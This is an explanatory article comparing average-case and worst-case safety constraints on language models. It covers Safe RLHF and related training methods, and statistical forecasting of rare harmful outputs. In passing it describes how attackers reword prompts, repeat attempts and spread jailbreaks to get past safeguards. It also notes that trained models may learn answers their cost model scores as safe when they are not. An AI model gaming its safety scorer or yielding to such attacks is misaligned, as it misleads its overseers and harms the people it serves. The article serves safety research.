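# Safety constraints on language models: typical prompts or worst-case prompts

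## What does it mean to state a safety constraint over a distribution of prompts?

A safety constraint on a language model limits the harmful answers the model may give. Developers usually state the limit as the fraction of prompts that get a harmful answer, and they usually measure that fraction on the prompts ordinary users send. A person who wants a harmful answer sends different prompts, trying one wording after another and keeping whichever works, so an average over everyone's prompts may be a poor guide to how often those attempts succeed.

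### Prompts, safeguards and jailbreaks

A prompt is everything the model reads before it answers, including the user's latest message, the earlier turns of the conversation and often a system prompt, which holds standing instructions from the company running the service. The earlier turns matter for safety because the model's answers can add up to something harmful even when no single message looks harmful. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies such conversations and proves that a safeguard with access to only a fixed number of recent messages cannot, in general, stop every attack of this kind and still help harmless users.

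A model first learns to continue text from an enormous body of writing, some of it harmful. Developers then give it safety training, in which people or other models judge its answers and further training makes approved kinds of answer, such as refusals of harmful requests, more likely. As La Malfa and colleagues point out, a model that refuses every request avoids all harm and helps nobody, so a limit on harm is meaningful only alongside a requirement of usefulness.

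Developers can also place filters outside the model. An input filter is a classifier that checks the prompt and can block it, and an output filter checks the answer and can cut it off. Developers choose how readily the filters trigger. For its model Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin on cybersecurity and accepted that its classifiers would keep blocking some harmless uses.

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should block. Whether it succeeds depends on which safeguards are switched on. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) target the model alone, without the classifiers that protect the public product. The same prompt can succeed much more often against the model alone than against the whole system, so a published success rate is hard to interpret unless the developer states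 which was tested.

### The deployment distribution and the prompt failure rate

The deployment distribution, P, gives the probability of each prompt reaching a model in ordinary use. Nobody can write P down, but a company can sample from it using its own traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They picked user messages uniformly at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, kept each conversation up to that message, and had a new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release.

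Their study covered about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. It excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from OpenAI's coding product and API. So P is the distribution for only some of one company's users over a few months. P is different for a coding assistant, and for the same chatbot a year later.

Write f(x) for the prompt failure rate, the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt x. This is a probability because a language model builds its answer from tokens (words or pieces of words) and normally draws each one at random from a list of weighted candidates. The same prompt can get a harmless answer on Monday and a harmful one on Tuesday. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, define the quantity in steps:

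1. Fix the prompt x and a maximum answer length L.
2. Let the model generate an answer.
3. Pass the answer to a judge that returns 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The judge can be a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier or a human moderator.
4. f(x) is the probability that the judge returns 1.

Calculating f(x) exactly is infeasible because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with L. Nazeri and colleagues also observe that f(x) is rarely exactly zero, even after safety training. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) calls the same quantity "query-risk" and shows how much a single test can miss. The paper tests five fairly small open models on 313 harmful requests, none of which uses a jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next token, it answered 1.6%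 of the requests harmfully. When 10,000 answers to each request were sampled from the same model, 74.0% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer.

f(x) also varies between prompts that mean the same thing. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, without attempting an attack, and found that this could change f(x) by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated rate for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.02% with the original wording to 45% with the worst rewording.

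An average failure rate over the prompt distribution P combines two sources of chance: which prompt arrives and which answer the model gives. A rate of 0.1% could mean that every prompt fails one time in a thousand, or that one prompt in a thousand always fails and the rest never do. The company would see the same number of harmful answers on average in both cases, but the difference matters to someone trying to get a harmful answer. In the first case, they need about a thousand tries with any prompt. In the second, they have to find a prompt that fails, but it will then work every time.

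### An invented example

The following numbers are made up. Suppose all ordinary traffic falls into four groups, and the model fails at the same rate on every prompt within a group. A fifth group contains prompts that nobody sends in ordinary use.

| Group | Share of traffic | Prompt failure rate f(x) | Harmful answers per million prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Everyday | 90% | 0.01% | 90 |
| 2. Sensitive | 9% | 0.1% | 90 |
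| 3. Borderline | 0.9% | 2% | 180 |
| 4. Disguised | 0.1% | 40% | 400 |
| 5. Unseen | 0% | 100% | 0 |

To get the average, multiply each group's share by its failure rate and add the results:

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.09 × 0.001 + 0.009 × 0.02 + 0.001 × 0.4 = 0.00076

That is 0.076%, or 760 harmful answers per million prompts. A developer who had promised to stay below 0.1% would have kept the promise.

A user who sends only disguised prompts gets a harmful answer 40% of the time, more than 500 times the average rate. If the attempts are independent, five of them give a 92% chance of at least one harmful answer. The average is still correct for a prompt picked at random from the traffic, but it doesn't apply to a user who chooses which kind of prompt to send.

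The unseen prompts lie outside the support of P, the set of prompts to which P gives more than zero probability, so their failure rate is multiplied by zero in the average. The average would be 0.076% whether the model always failed on them or never did. A large enough sample of traffic would include disguised prompts, about a thousand in every million, but no sample from P, however large, would contain an unseen prompt.

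### Four forms of constraint

The loosest common form limits the mean of f over the deployment distribution:

Σ P(x) f(x) ≤ ε

Here ε (epsilon) is the permitted rate, and the sum runs over all prompts. The example passes at ε = 0.1%. This is an average-case constraint, which training methods often use because it is tractable. For example, *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) starts with a condition on every response and replaces it with an expected value.

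A share limit instead counts the prompts that fail too often. It requires that no more than a fraction δ (delta) of prompts, weighted by P, have a failure rate above some threshold τ (tau):

P( f(x) > τ ) ≤ δ

If τ is 10%, both the disguised and the unseen prompts in the example exceed it. The disguised ones make up 0.1% of traffic and the unseen ones none of it, so the model passes if δ is 0.5% and fails if δ is 0.05%. Whether a share limit is stricter than a limit on the mean depends on the choice of τ and δ. A mean of at most 0.1% implies that no more than 1% of prompts can fail at a rate of 10% or higher, since a larger share would push the mean over its limit. A share limit at that threshold therefore adds a restriction only when δ is below 1%.

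Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, argue for a related compromise in image recognition. They ask a classifier to withstand most small changes to its input rather than all of them, because training against the worst change can make a model too conservative. For language models, the verification tool in *BEAVER* (2025) classes individual prompts as risky or not and then certifies how large the risky share is. In the privacy tests, at least 42% of prompts were risky for each of five models, with 95% confidence. Those prompts came from a bank of adversarial instructions, not from ordinary traffic, so the result cannot be used as the risky share under P. Even under P, a limit on the risky share, like a limit on the mean, gives no weight to unseen prompts.

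Stricter again is a limit on the mean under every distribution in an ambiguity set, a stated collection of prompt distributions that includes P and others that might replace it:

Σ Q(x) f(x) ≤ ε for every Q in the set

The idea comes from distributionally robust optimization, which studies decisions that do best under the worst distribution in such a set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) describe it in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* as a blend of averaging and worst-case planning. If the set includes a distribution in which disguised prompts grow from 0.1% to 1% of traffic, at the expense of everyday ones, the mean under that distribution is about 0.44%, and the model that met the 0.1% limit under P now fails it. If the set instead includes one in which unseen prompts take 1% of traffic from the everyday group, the mean is about 1.08%. The constraint doesn't protect against either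 change if the set excludes both, so its meaning depends mostly on which distributions the set includes.

The strictest form drops the averaging and limits f(x) for every prompt:

f(x) ≤ ε for every x

The example fails at once, on both the disguised prompts and the unseen ones, which now count in full although nobody has sent them. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) treats this kind of requirement, that the model avoid harmful output whatever the prompt, as the central one for jailbreaks. La Malfa and colleagues formalize it by letting the attacker choose the harmful goal as well as the messages, so a guarantee has to hold for each goal and not just on average over likely ones. To rule out the model that refuses everything, they then look for the most helpful safeguard among those that never fail.

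With ε held fixed, three of these limits form a chain of implications. If f(x) ≤ ε for every prompt, the mean is at most ε under any distribution, including those in the ambiguity set. If the mean is at most ε for every distribution in the set, and the set includes P, then the ordinary average is at most ε too. The reverse implications do not hold, except when the ambiguity set contains every possible distribution. The set then includes distributions that put all their probability on a single prompt, so the limit on the mean also limits f(x) for each prompt.

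Even the strictest form can allow a persistent attacker to succeed unless ε is zero. If the model fails on a prompt 0.1% of the time, an attacker who submits that prompt a thousand times independently has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. One of OpenAI's measures for GPT-6 Astra accounts for repeated attempts. It allows n attempts by an attacker that adapts to the model's replies, and counts the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe help in all n.

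### Natural drift and chosen prompts

The prompts a model receives can move away from P for two reasons. One is natural drift, as when people ask about new events, students come back in September, or a company adds a feature that attracts users with other needs. Nobody is trying to make f(x) large, so failure rates may rise or fall, and for ordinary chat they seem to change only modestly. When Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's replies to prompts from its own period with its replies to prompts from the time of GPT-5.2, the largest change in any category of misbehavior was about 2.5-fold. The forecasts as a whole had larger errors, in one case a factor of 21, but the largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real product.

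Much older prompts can predict current failures better than one might expect. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, to predict how often recent OpenAI models misbehave in real use. The predictions were off by a factor of roughly three on average. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of failure most closely tied to agentic work, in which a model uses tools and carries out long tasks, as for the other categories. Such work hardly appears in WildChat. Natural drift can therefore be severe when people start using a model for something new.

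The distribution can also change because somebody wants the model to fail. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023), a philosophical treatment of when people can rely on a model's output, separates ordinary changes in data from those that interested parties make to manipulate the result. Both replace P with some other distribution Q, and the same formulas cover both, but an attacker chooses Q to cause failures. If natural drift doubled the share of disguised prompts in the invented example, the average failure rate would rise from 0.076% to about 0.12%. An attacker who has found the disguised prompts sends only those, which raises the rate to 40%, and one who has found the unseen prompts can raise it to 100%.

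The boundary between the two can also move, because attacks spread. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* notes that attacks change the data distribution once they become common enough. Suppose someone publishes one of the unseen prompts and users copy it until it makes up 0.1% of traffic, displacing everyday prompts. The prompt is now in the support of P, and the average failure rate rises from 0.076% to about 0.18%, even though the model hasn't changed.

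## What do average-case constraints promise, and when are they enough?

Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023) is the best-known method for training a language model under an average-case constraint. Most later methods solve the same problem with less compute or try to fix Safe RLHF's weaknesses.

### How Safe RLHF works

RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a scoring model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model learns to give answers that score highly. With a single score, annotators have to weigh helpfulness against harm themselves, for instance when a detailed answer to a dangerous question competes with a polite refusal. Safe RLHF separates the two judgments:

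1. Annotators label an answer safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They also compare answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
2. A reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons to give each answer a score, R(x, y), where x is the prompt and y is the answer.
3. A cost model learns from the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels to give a second score, C(x, y). Its training pushes harmful answers above 0 and safe ones below 0.
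4. The language model learns to earn as much reward as it can within a limit on cost.

Annotators agreed with one another more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69% and 67% of the time) than when they gave one overall preference (62%).

For the last step, Dai and colleagues first wrote down the constraint they wanted:

C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every training prompt x and every answer y the model can give

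They then set it aside as too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, explain the difficulty: the limit would have to hold for every possible answer. Since f(x) is rarely exactly zero, hardly any model could pass. Dai and colleagues limited the average instead:

mean of C(x, y) + d ≤ 0

The developer chooses the number d, and a larger d makes the limit stricter. Neither version covers prompts outside the training distribution.

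The Lagrangian method merges the two goals, high reward and low cost, into one score:

R(x, y) − λ C(x, y)

Here λ (lambda) is the weight on harm, and an answer's score is its reward minus λ times its cost. Suppose a risky answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 4, while a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −4. At λ = 0.2 the risky answer scores higher, 2.2 to 0.8. At λ = 0.5 the refusal scores higher, 2 to 1. Training alternates between improving the model at the current λ and adjusting λ, which goes up when the average cost is over the limit and down when it is under. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed values of λ between 0.01 and 100. The extreme values sacrificed either helpfulness or harmlessness, and even the moderate ones gave worse results than the adjustable λ.

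After three rounds of training on Alpaca-7B, a small open model, the share of answers that human annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on the evaluation set. That set combined prompts written for the 14 harm categories, prompts from public datasets, and a tenth of the prompts from each round of attacks by the researchers. This is a large improvement on difficult prompts, but 2.45% isn't an estimate of the failure rate over the deployment distribution P. The training prompts were a similar mixture, so the constraint applied to an average over prompts the researchers had assembled.

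### Safety compensation

A limit on average cost has a weakness: very safe answers can offset unsafe ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". Suppose two prompts are equally common. The model's answer to one has a cost of −4, which is very safe, and its answer to the other has a cost of +2, which is unsafe. The average is (−4 + 2) / 2 = −1, so the model meets a limit of 0 even though half the prompts get an unsafe answer. If the safe answer became more cautious, with a cost of −10, the unsafe answer's cost could rise to +10 and the model would still meet the limit.

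In an early experiment for *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) set a limit of 0 on mean cost and tested their models on 2,000 prompts, with five answers to each. The version they judged best had a mean cost of −0.58, with a spread of ±16.70. If that spread is a standard deviation and the costs roughly follow a bell curve, about 49% of the answers scored as unsafe. Another version had a much lower mean cost, −9.47, but the researchers preferred the first because it earned more reward within the limit.

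That preference follows from how the problem is set up. A model whose mean cost is below the limit could have been more helpful, so training tends to push the cost up to the limit. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, show mathematically that in their version of the problem, the best model's mean cost is exactly at the limit whenever the limit affects the solution.

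A simpler scale, with a cost of 0 for a safe answer and 1 for a harmful one, removes the cancellation because safe answers can no longer offset harmful ones. The model in the two-prompt example then has a mean cost of 0.5, so it fails any limit below that. On this scale, the mean cost equals the mean of the prompt failure rate, f(x). Because it is still an average over prompts, it can be low even when a few prompts always fail.

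Peng and colleagues keep the original scale but count every negative cost as 0 before taking the average. The two answers in the example then have costs of 0 and 2, which average 1, so the model fails the constraint. The average can now be 0 only if no answer has a cost above 0, which lets reinforcement learning apply the constraint to every answer. During training, safe answers affect the model only through their helpfulness, while unsafe answers also bring a penalty. The penalty rate can rise up to a cap but can never fall.

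The researchers compared their method with Safe RLHF on two small models:

| Model and training | Mean cost | Safe answers, by cost model | Safe answers, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before safety training | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B, Rectified Policy Optimization | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, before safety training | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
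| Llama 3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, Rectified Policy Optimization | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

Both Safe RLHF models had an average cost far below the limit of 0, but the cost model still classified 9% and 23% of their answers as unsafe. Rectified Policy Optimization did better without making either model less helpful than it was at the start. It still didn't meet the constraint on every answer, even on test prompts of the same kind as the training prompts. GPT-4 graded much more harshly than the cost model. Part of the gap may be because GPT-4 graded answers to a largely different set of prompts, but the models had also trained against the cost model and may have learned to give answers that it scored as safe and GPT-4 did not.

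### Stricter versions

Safe RLHF limits an average that developers can only estimate, so a model may pass because of a lucky sample. HC-RLHF (the HC is for "high-confidence") adds a statistical test. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, divide the prompts into two groups and train a candidate model on one of them, under a deliberately pessimistic cost limit. The candidate answers the held-out prompts, and the researchers calculate an upper bound on its true mean cost:

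upper bound = sample mean + t × s / √m

Here m is the number of held-out prompts, s is the standard deviation of the costs, and t is a factor that grows with the confidence required. If the bound is over the limit, the method returns no model.

The probability of returning a model whose true mean cost is over the limit is then at most δ, which the developer chooses. With δ = 10%, the procedure would avoid this error at least 90% of the time if repeated with fresh data. This doesn't mean that 90% of prompts or answers are safe. The model with costs of −4 and +2 has a standard deviation of 3, so with 4,000 held-out prompts its upper bound would be about −0.94. It would easily pass a limit of 0, and the developer could be very confident that its mean cost is under the limit even though it gives unsafe answers half the time.

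In 30 runs with δ = 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model over the limit. A method that failed exactly 10% of the time would have about a 4% chance of no failures in 30 runs, so the result supports the guarantee. The guarantee treats the sample mean as normally distributed, which is usually reasonable for a large sample. It also requires prompts in deployment to follow the same distribution as those in training, which is a more serious condition. Chittepu and colleagues point out that users may reword their requests to evade detection, and leave that problem to future work.

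A developer can constrain the whole distribution of costs instead of testing the average more carefully. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) aims to do this with Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), a method based on first-order stochastic dominance. To apply the idea, a developer sorts the new model's answers from lowest to highest cost, does the same for a reference model, and compares the two lists rank by rank. The new model passes if, at every rank, its cost is no higher than the reference model's. The reference is normally the same model before safety training.

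Suppose half of the reference model's answers have a cost of −1 and half have a cost of +1. A model with half its answers at −4 and half at +2 has a lower mean cost, but it fails because its worse half has a higher cost than the reference's worse half. The result depends heavily on the reference. The same model passes against a reference with costs of −1 and +3, although half of the model's answers are still unsafe. Because the lists mix answers to all prompts, the answers to an individual prompt can also become more dangerous even when the cost at every rank falls.

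RAD's training condition is looser than true dominance because it adds up the improvements and ignores the ranks that get worse. Against the first reference, the better half of the answers improves by 3, an average of 1.5 over all the answers, so the model would satisfy a required improvement of 1 despite its worse half. The mathematical guarantee holds fully only when no rank gets worse, which the researchers say is typically close to true by the end of training.

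Developers can also give some ranks more weight than others. Equal weights control the mean, while putting all the weight on the most harmful answers controls conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean over the worst fraction of cases. The researchers suggest that a medical service might need to tolerate almost no harmful answers, while a general assistant could tolerate more.

On ordinary test prompts from the same dataset as the training data, the cost model rated 93% of Safe RLHF's answers safe, against 88% to 97% for the versions of RAD, with the CVaR version at 97%. The researchers then tested the models on HarmBench, a collection of adversarial requests absent from training, and used GPT-4o mini to judge which of two answers was less harmful. It chose the CVaR version on 28.6% of prompts and Safe RLHF on 24.9%, with ties on the rest, and these shares varied by seven or eight percentage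 points between training runs. A version with a more gradual weighting won by a wider margin, 30.4% to 20.7%. Giving more weight to the worst answers in training may therefore help somewhat on unfamiliar prompts, but such comparisons don't give a failure rate for either model.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) also constrains the average, but replaces the adjustable penalty weight with a fixed penalty that applies only when the mean cost is over the limit. The method resembles Rectified Policy Optimization, except that it takes the average before counting negative results as 0. On the original scale, costs of −4 and +2 would therefore average −1 and bring no penalty. Pandit and colleagues reduce this problem by scoring harm between 0 and 1. They state that their guarantee holds "in expectation (not per-sample)", and argue that a limit on every answer would make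 training brittle.

They tested the model on 120 jailbreak prompts it had not seen in training. Their own cost model rated 106 of its answers safe, compared with 22 for Safe RLHF, but the comparison may favor their model because it was trained against that cost model. Cost models can also make plain mistakes. When a novelist asked how a character might pick a lock, Safe RLHF's cost model rated one answer unsafe although it recommended calling a locksmith or waiting. Dai and colleagues' combined cost model classified about 86% of test answers correctly. A guarantee about mean cost applies to these scores, so it limits actual harm only as far as the scores are right.

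Du and colleagues use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. They prove a bound on how far the mean cost can exceed the limit. The bound shrinks with more rounds of training, more human safety labels and preference data that cover more of the possible prompts and answers. But it grows with the number of possible prompt–answer pairs, which is extremely large for ordinary text. The proof is therefore better evidence that the method works with enough data than that any particular model is safe.

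The formal results compare as follows:

| Method | What the result establishes | Stated probability | Prompts covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | No formal guarantee; training aims for a mean cost within the limit | None | Training distribution |
| Rectified Policy Optimization | No unsafe answers, if a model can achieve this and training finds the exact optimum | None | Training distribution |
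| HC-RLHF | Mean cost within the limit | At least 1 − δ | Distribution of the held-out prompts |
| RAD | Lower weighted cost than the reference model, if no rank gets worse | None | Training distribution |
| Fixed penalty | Mean cost at most slightly over the limit, if the penalty is large enough and training finds the exact optimum | None | Training distribution |
| Primal-dual DPO | Mean cost over the limit by no more than a calculated bound | At least 1 − δ | Training distribution |

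Some developers leave the language model unchanged and apply the constraint when it answers. In a 2026 method from Chittepu and colleagues, the model drafts several answers and a program picks the one with the best combined score for reward and harm. The researchers set the weight on harm using a small sample of prompts, and warn that it may be wrong if users send prompts unlike those in the sample.

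### When an average is enough

Average-case constraints work well for harms that are small, additive and reversible. Suppose a chatbot sometimes gives mildly rude answers, each of which does about the same small amount of harm. The total harm over a million prompts is a million times the mean harm per prompt, whichever prompts cause it. Users can ignore a rude answer or ask again. It would not be worth making the chatbot noticeably less useful to everyone to remove a rude answer that one person a year would see.

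Developers can also measure averages. If the true failure rate is 0.076%, as in the earlier invented example, a random sample of 100,000 prompts will usually give an estimate between about 0.06% and 0.09%. The sample size needed doesn't depend on how many possible prompts there are, but measuring much rarer failures requires much larger samples.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes the argument more precise in the 2021 essay *Low-stakes alignment*. Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of the system's decisions. We then care about its average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. Under these conditions, a change in the prompts does only limited damage because developers can respond before much harm accumulates. Suppose a published jailbreak causes 1,000 extra harmful answers per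 million prompts, the service receives a million prompts a day, and retraining takes a week. The service would give 7,000 extra harmful answers before the retraining is done. That would be a nuisance if the answers are rude, but could be a disaster if they are instructions for making a weapon.

An average-case constraint can be enough even when some users attack the model, if a successful attack does little harm. Suppose a user spends an hour getting a chatbot to swear. The average may underestimate how often such users succeed, but the error matters little because the result is only a swear word.

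Christiano considers the opposite case in *Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance*, a 2018 essay. If a powerful system can quickly cause irreversible damage, good average performance on the training distribution isn't enough. Its failures must also not be too severe, even if they are rare or occur only on new distributions. Christiano is mainly concerned with what an AI system might do itself, but much the same reasoning applies to a person who wants help with a weapon. One complete answer may be all they need, and retraining the model afterwards won't remove the copies they have saved or shared.

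An average can account for severity by giving severe harms more weight, but it then loses its main practical advantage, which is that a developer can estimate it from a modest sample of prompts. Suppose a rude answer counts as 1 and a usable set of weapon instructions counts as 100 million. If a model gives rude answers to 0.076% of prompts and weapon instructions to one in a billion, the rude answers add 0.00076 to the mean harm per prompt and the instructions add 0.1. The rare harm dominates the average, as it should. But a sample of 100,000 prompts would almost certainly produce no weapon instructions, so the developer would estimate their contribution as zero. The rate of one in a billion also depends on how many people are looking for the instructions and how hard they try, and it could rise sharply once one of them found a prompt that worked.

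## Can tests on ordinary prompts reveal rare failures?

If a model passes a test on a few thousand ordinary prompts, that is weak evidence about a failure that happens once in a million prompts. This is true even in the easiest case for testing, where the test prompts and the users' prompts all come from the same deployment distribution P and nobody tries to make the model fail. A service that receives a billion prompts a day would produce about a thousand such failures daily.

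### What a clean test establishes

Let p be the model's mean failure rate over P. The developer runs m independent tests, each with a newly drawn prompt and one answer. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all of them pass with probability

(1 − p)^m

If every test does pass, the developer can rule out any value of p that would have made this outcome unlikely. At 95% confidence, the highest value that remains is the one for which

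(1 − p)^m = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives m × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is

p ≈ 3/m

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its use in medicine back to 1975. Drug companies use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial had.

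| Tests, all clean | Upper limit on the failure rate | Harmful answers per billion prompts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1,000 |

Certifying a failure rate of at most one in a million therefore takes about three million clean tests, or 4.6 million at 99% confidence. The model's true rate also has to be far below the limit for it to pass reliably. If the true rate were one in two million, half the limit, the model would still have a 78% chance of failing at least once in three million tests. For a 95% chance of no failures, the rate would have to be about one in 58 million.

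The judge that labels the answers needs to be very reliable. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, three million tests will produce about 300 false alarms for people to check. If it misses harmful answers, the tests may show no failures even though some occurred.

### Measuring how close each prompt comes to failure

A pass-or-fail test also loses information, because a single refusal doesn't show whether a prompt fails one time in ten or one time in ten billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates each prompt's probability of failure and uses the highest values to forecast failures across many more prompts. The paper's "elicitation probability" is the prompt failure rate, f(x), for whichever behavior the developer is worried about.

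They forecast three quantities for a deployment of n prompts:

- Worst-query risk is the highest f(x) among the n prompts.
- Behavior frequency is the share of prompts for which f(x) is above a threshold τ. A share limit restricts this same quantity.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer if the model answers each prompt once. It equals 1 − (1 − f(x₁)) × (1 − f(x₂)) × … × (1 − f(xₙ)).

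Worst-query risk, behavior frequency and aggregate risk can differ greatly for the same model. If each of 100,000 prompts has a failure rate of 0.001%, the worst-query risk is only 0.001%. The behavior frequency, which is the share of prompts whose failure rate exceeds a threshold, is zero for any threshold above that rate. But the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one failure when each prompt is run once, is 63%. Jones and colleagues found cases of high aggregate risk in which no single prompt was especially dangerous.

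All three forecasts depend on the tail quantile, Q(n), which is the failure rate that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. Among 1,000 random prompts, the highest failure rate, f(x), is usually near Q(1,000), so the researchers use Q(n) as their forecast of worst-query risk. To forecast behavior frequency, they find the n at which Q(n) equals the threshold τ and take 1/n as the frequency. For aggregate risk, they simulate a deployment by drawing failure rates at random from the measured and forecast quantiles.

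### The straight-line forecast

A developer who has tested 1,000 prompts can estimate Q(100) directly, but has to extrapolate to get Q(100,000). One way to extrapolate is to use extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. Its central theorem is that, under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest value approaches one of three families (Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull). Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, for which the tail becomes a straight line on a suitable scale. They support this choice by the fit to their data and by an analogy with the steady improvement of language models during training, but they don't prove it.

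The method has five steps:

1. Estimate f(x) for every evaluation prompt and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln f(x)). A higher failure rate gives a higher score.
2. Keep the ten highest scores. Among m prompts, about 1/m of the distribution lies above the highest score, 2/m above the next, and so on.
3. Fit a straight line, ln(share above ψ) = aψ + b, to these ten points by least squares.
4. Set the share to 1/n and solve for the score: ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.
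5. Convert the score back to a failure rate: Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

On such a line, the score rises by the same amount each time the share becomes ten times smaller. In this invented example with 1,000 evaluation prompts, it rises by 0.5:

| Share of prompts at or above this level | Score ψ | Failure rate f(x) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% | Measured |
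| 1 in 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 | 37% | Forecast |

The model fails on the worst prompt in the evaluation about 1% of the time, so a developer who asked for one answer to each prompt might well see no failure on it. The line still predicts that a deployment of 100,000 prompts will include one on which the model fails about 19% of the time.

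### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiments, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals to generate 100,000 queries on each, all intended to get harmful information. The researchers tested two Claude models and the base models Anthropic had developed them from. They used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast worst-query risk for sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

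They compared the straight line with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and extrapolates from its mean and spread. The baseline therefore depends mostly on typical prompts, while the straight line depends only on the most dangerous ones. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal baseline |
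|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of worst-query forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The last row matters most for safety, because a forecast that is too low can lead a developer to release a dangerous model. The straight-line forecast was too high about two-thirds of the time. The baseline's errors were largest for behavior frequency, averaging a factor of 2,000 or more.

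An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. The researchers report that 72% of the straight-line forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method is therefore usually informative but occasionally very wrong, and a developer with a single evaluation set can't tell whether its forecast is one of the very wrong ones. The average error fell by about 0.7 orders of magnitude when the evaluation set grew from 100 to 1,000 queries.

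Most of these results concern the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model to calculate. But many other wordings would satisfy a real user. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers instead sampled at least 100 answers to each query and counted those that contained a key piece of information. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 for reporting the highest rate in the evaluation set. The task was easier in some ways, because the deployments had at most 10,000 queries and sampling a few hundred answers can't measure very small rates. When the highest failure rate was below 50% in evaluation but above 50% in deployment, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

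### When the evaluation misses a kind of prompt

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the straight-line method on prompts from real users. They took 85,601 WildChat prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. With 44 evaluation prompts, the forecasts were too low for all eleven open models. At each model's worst deployment size, the typical shortfall ranged from a factor of 5 to 246.

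Forty-four prompts is a very small evaluation, and larger ones can produce the opposite error. In a related test on one of the models, Qwen3-0.6B, the forecasts were too low on average with 1,000 evaluation prompts and too high with 5,000 or 25,000. So the method can't be relied on to err on the side of caution.

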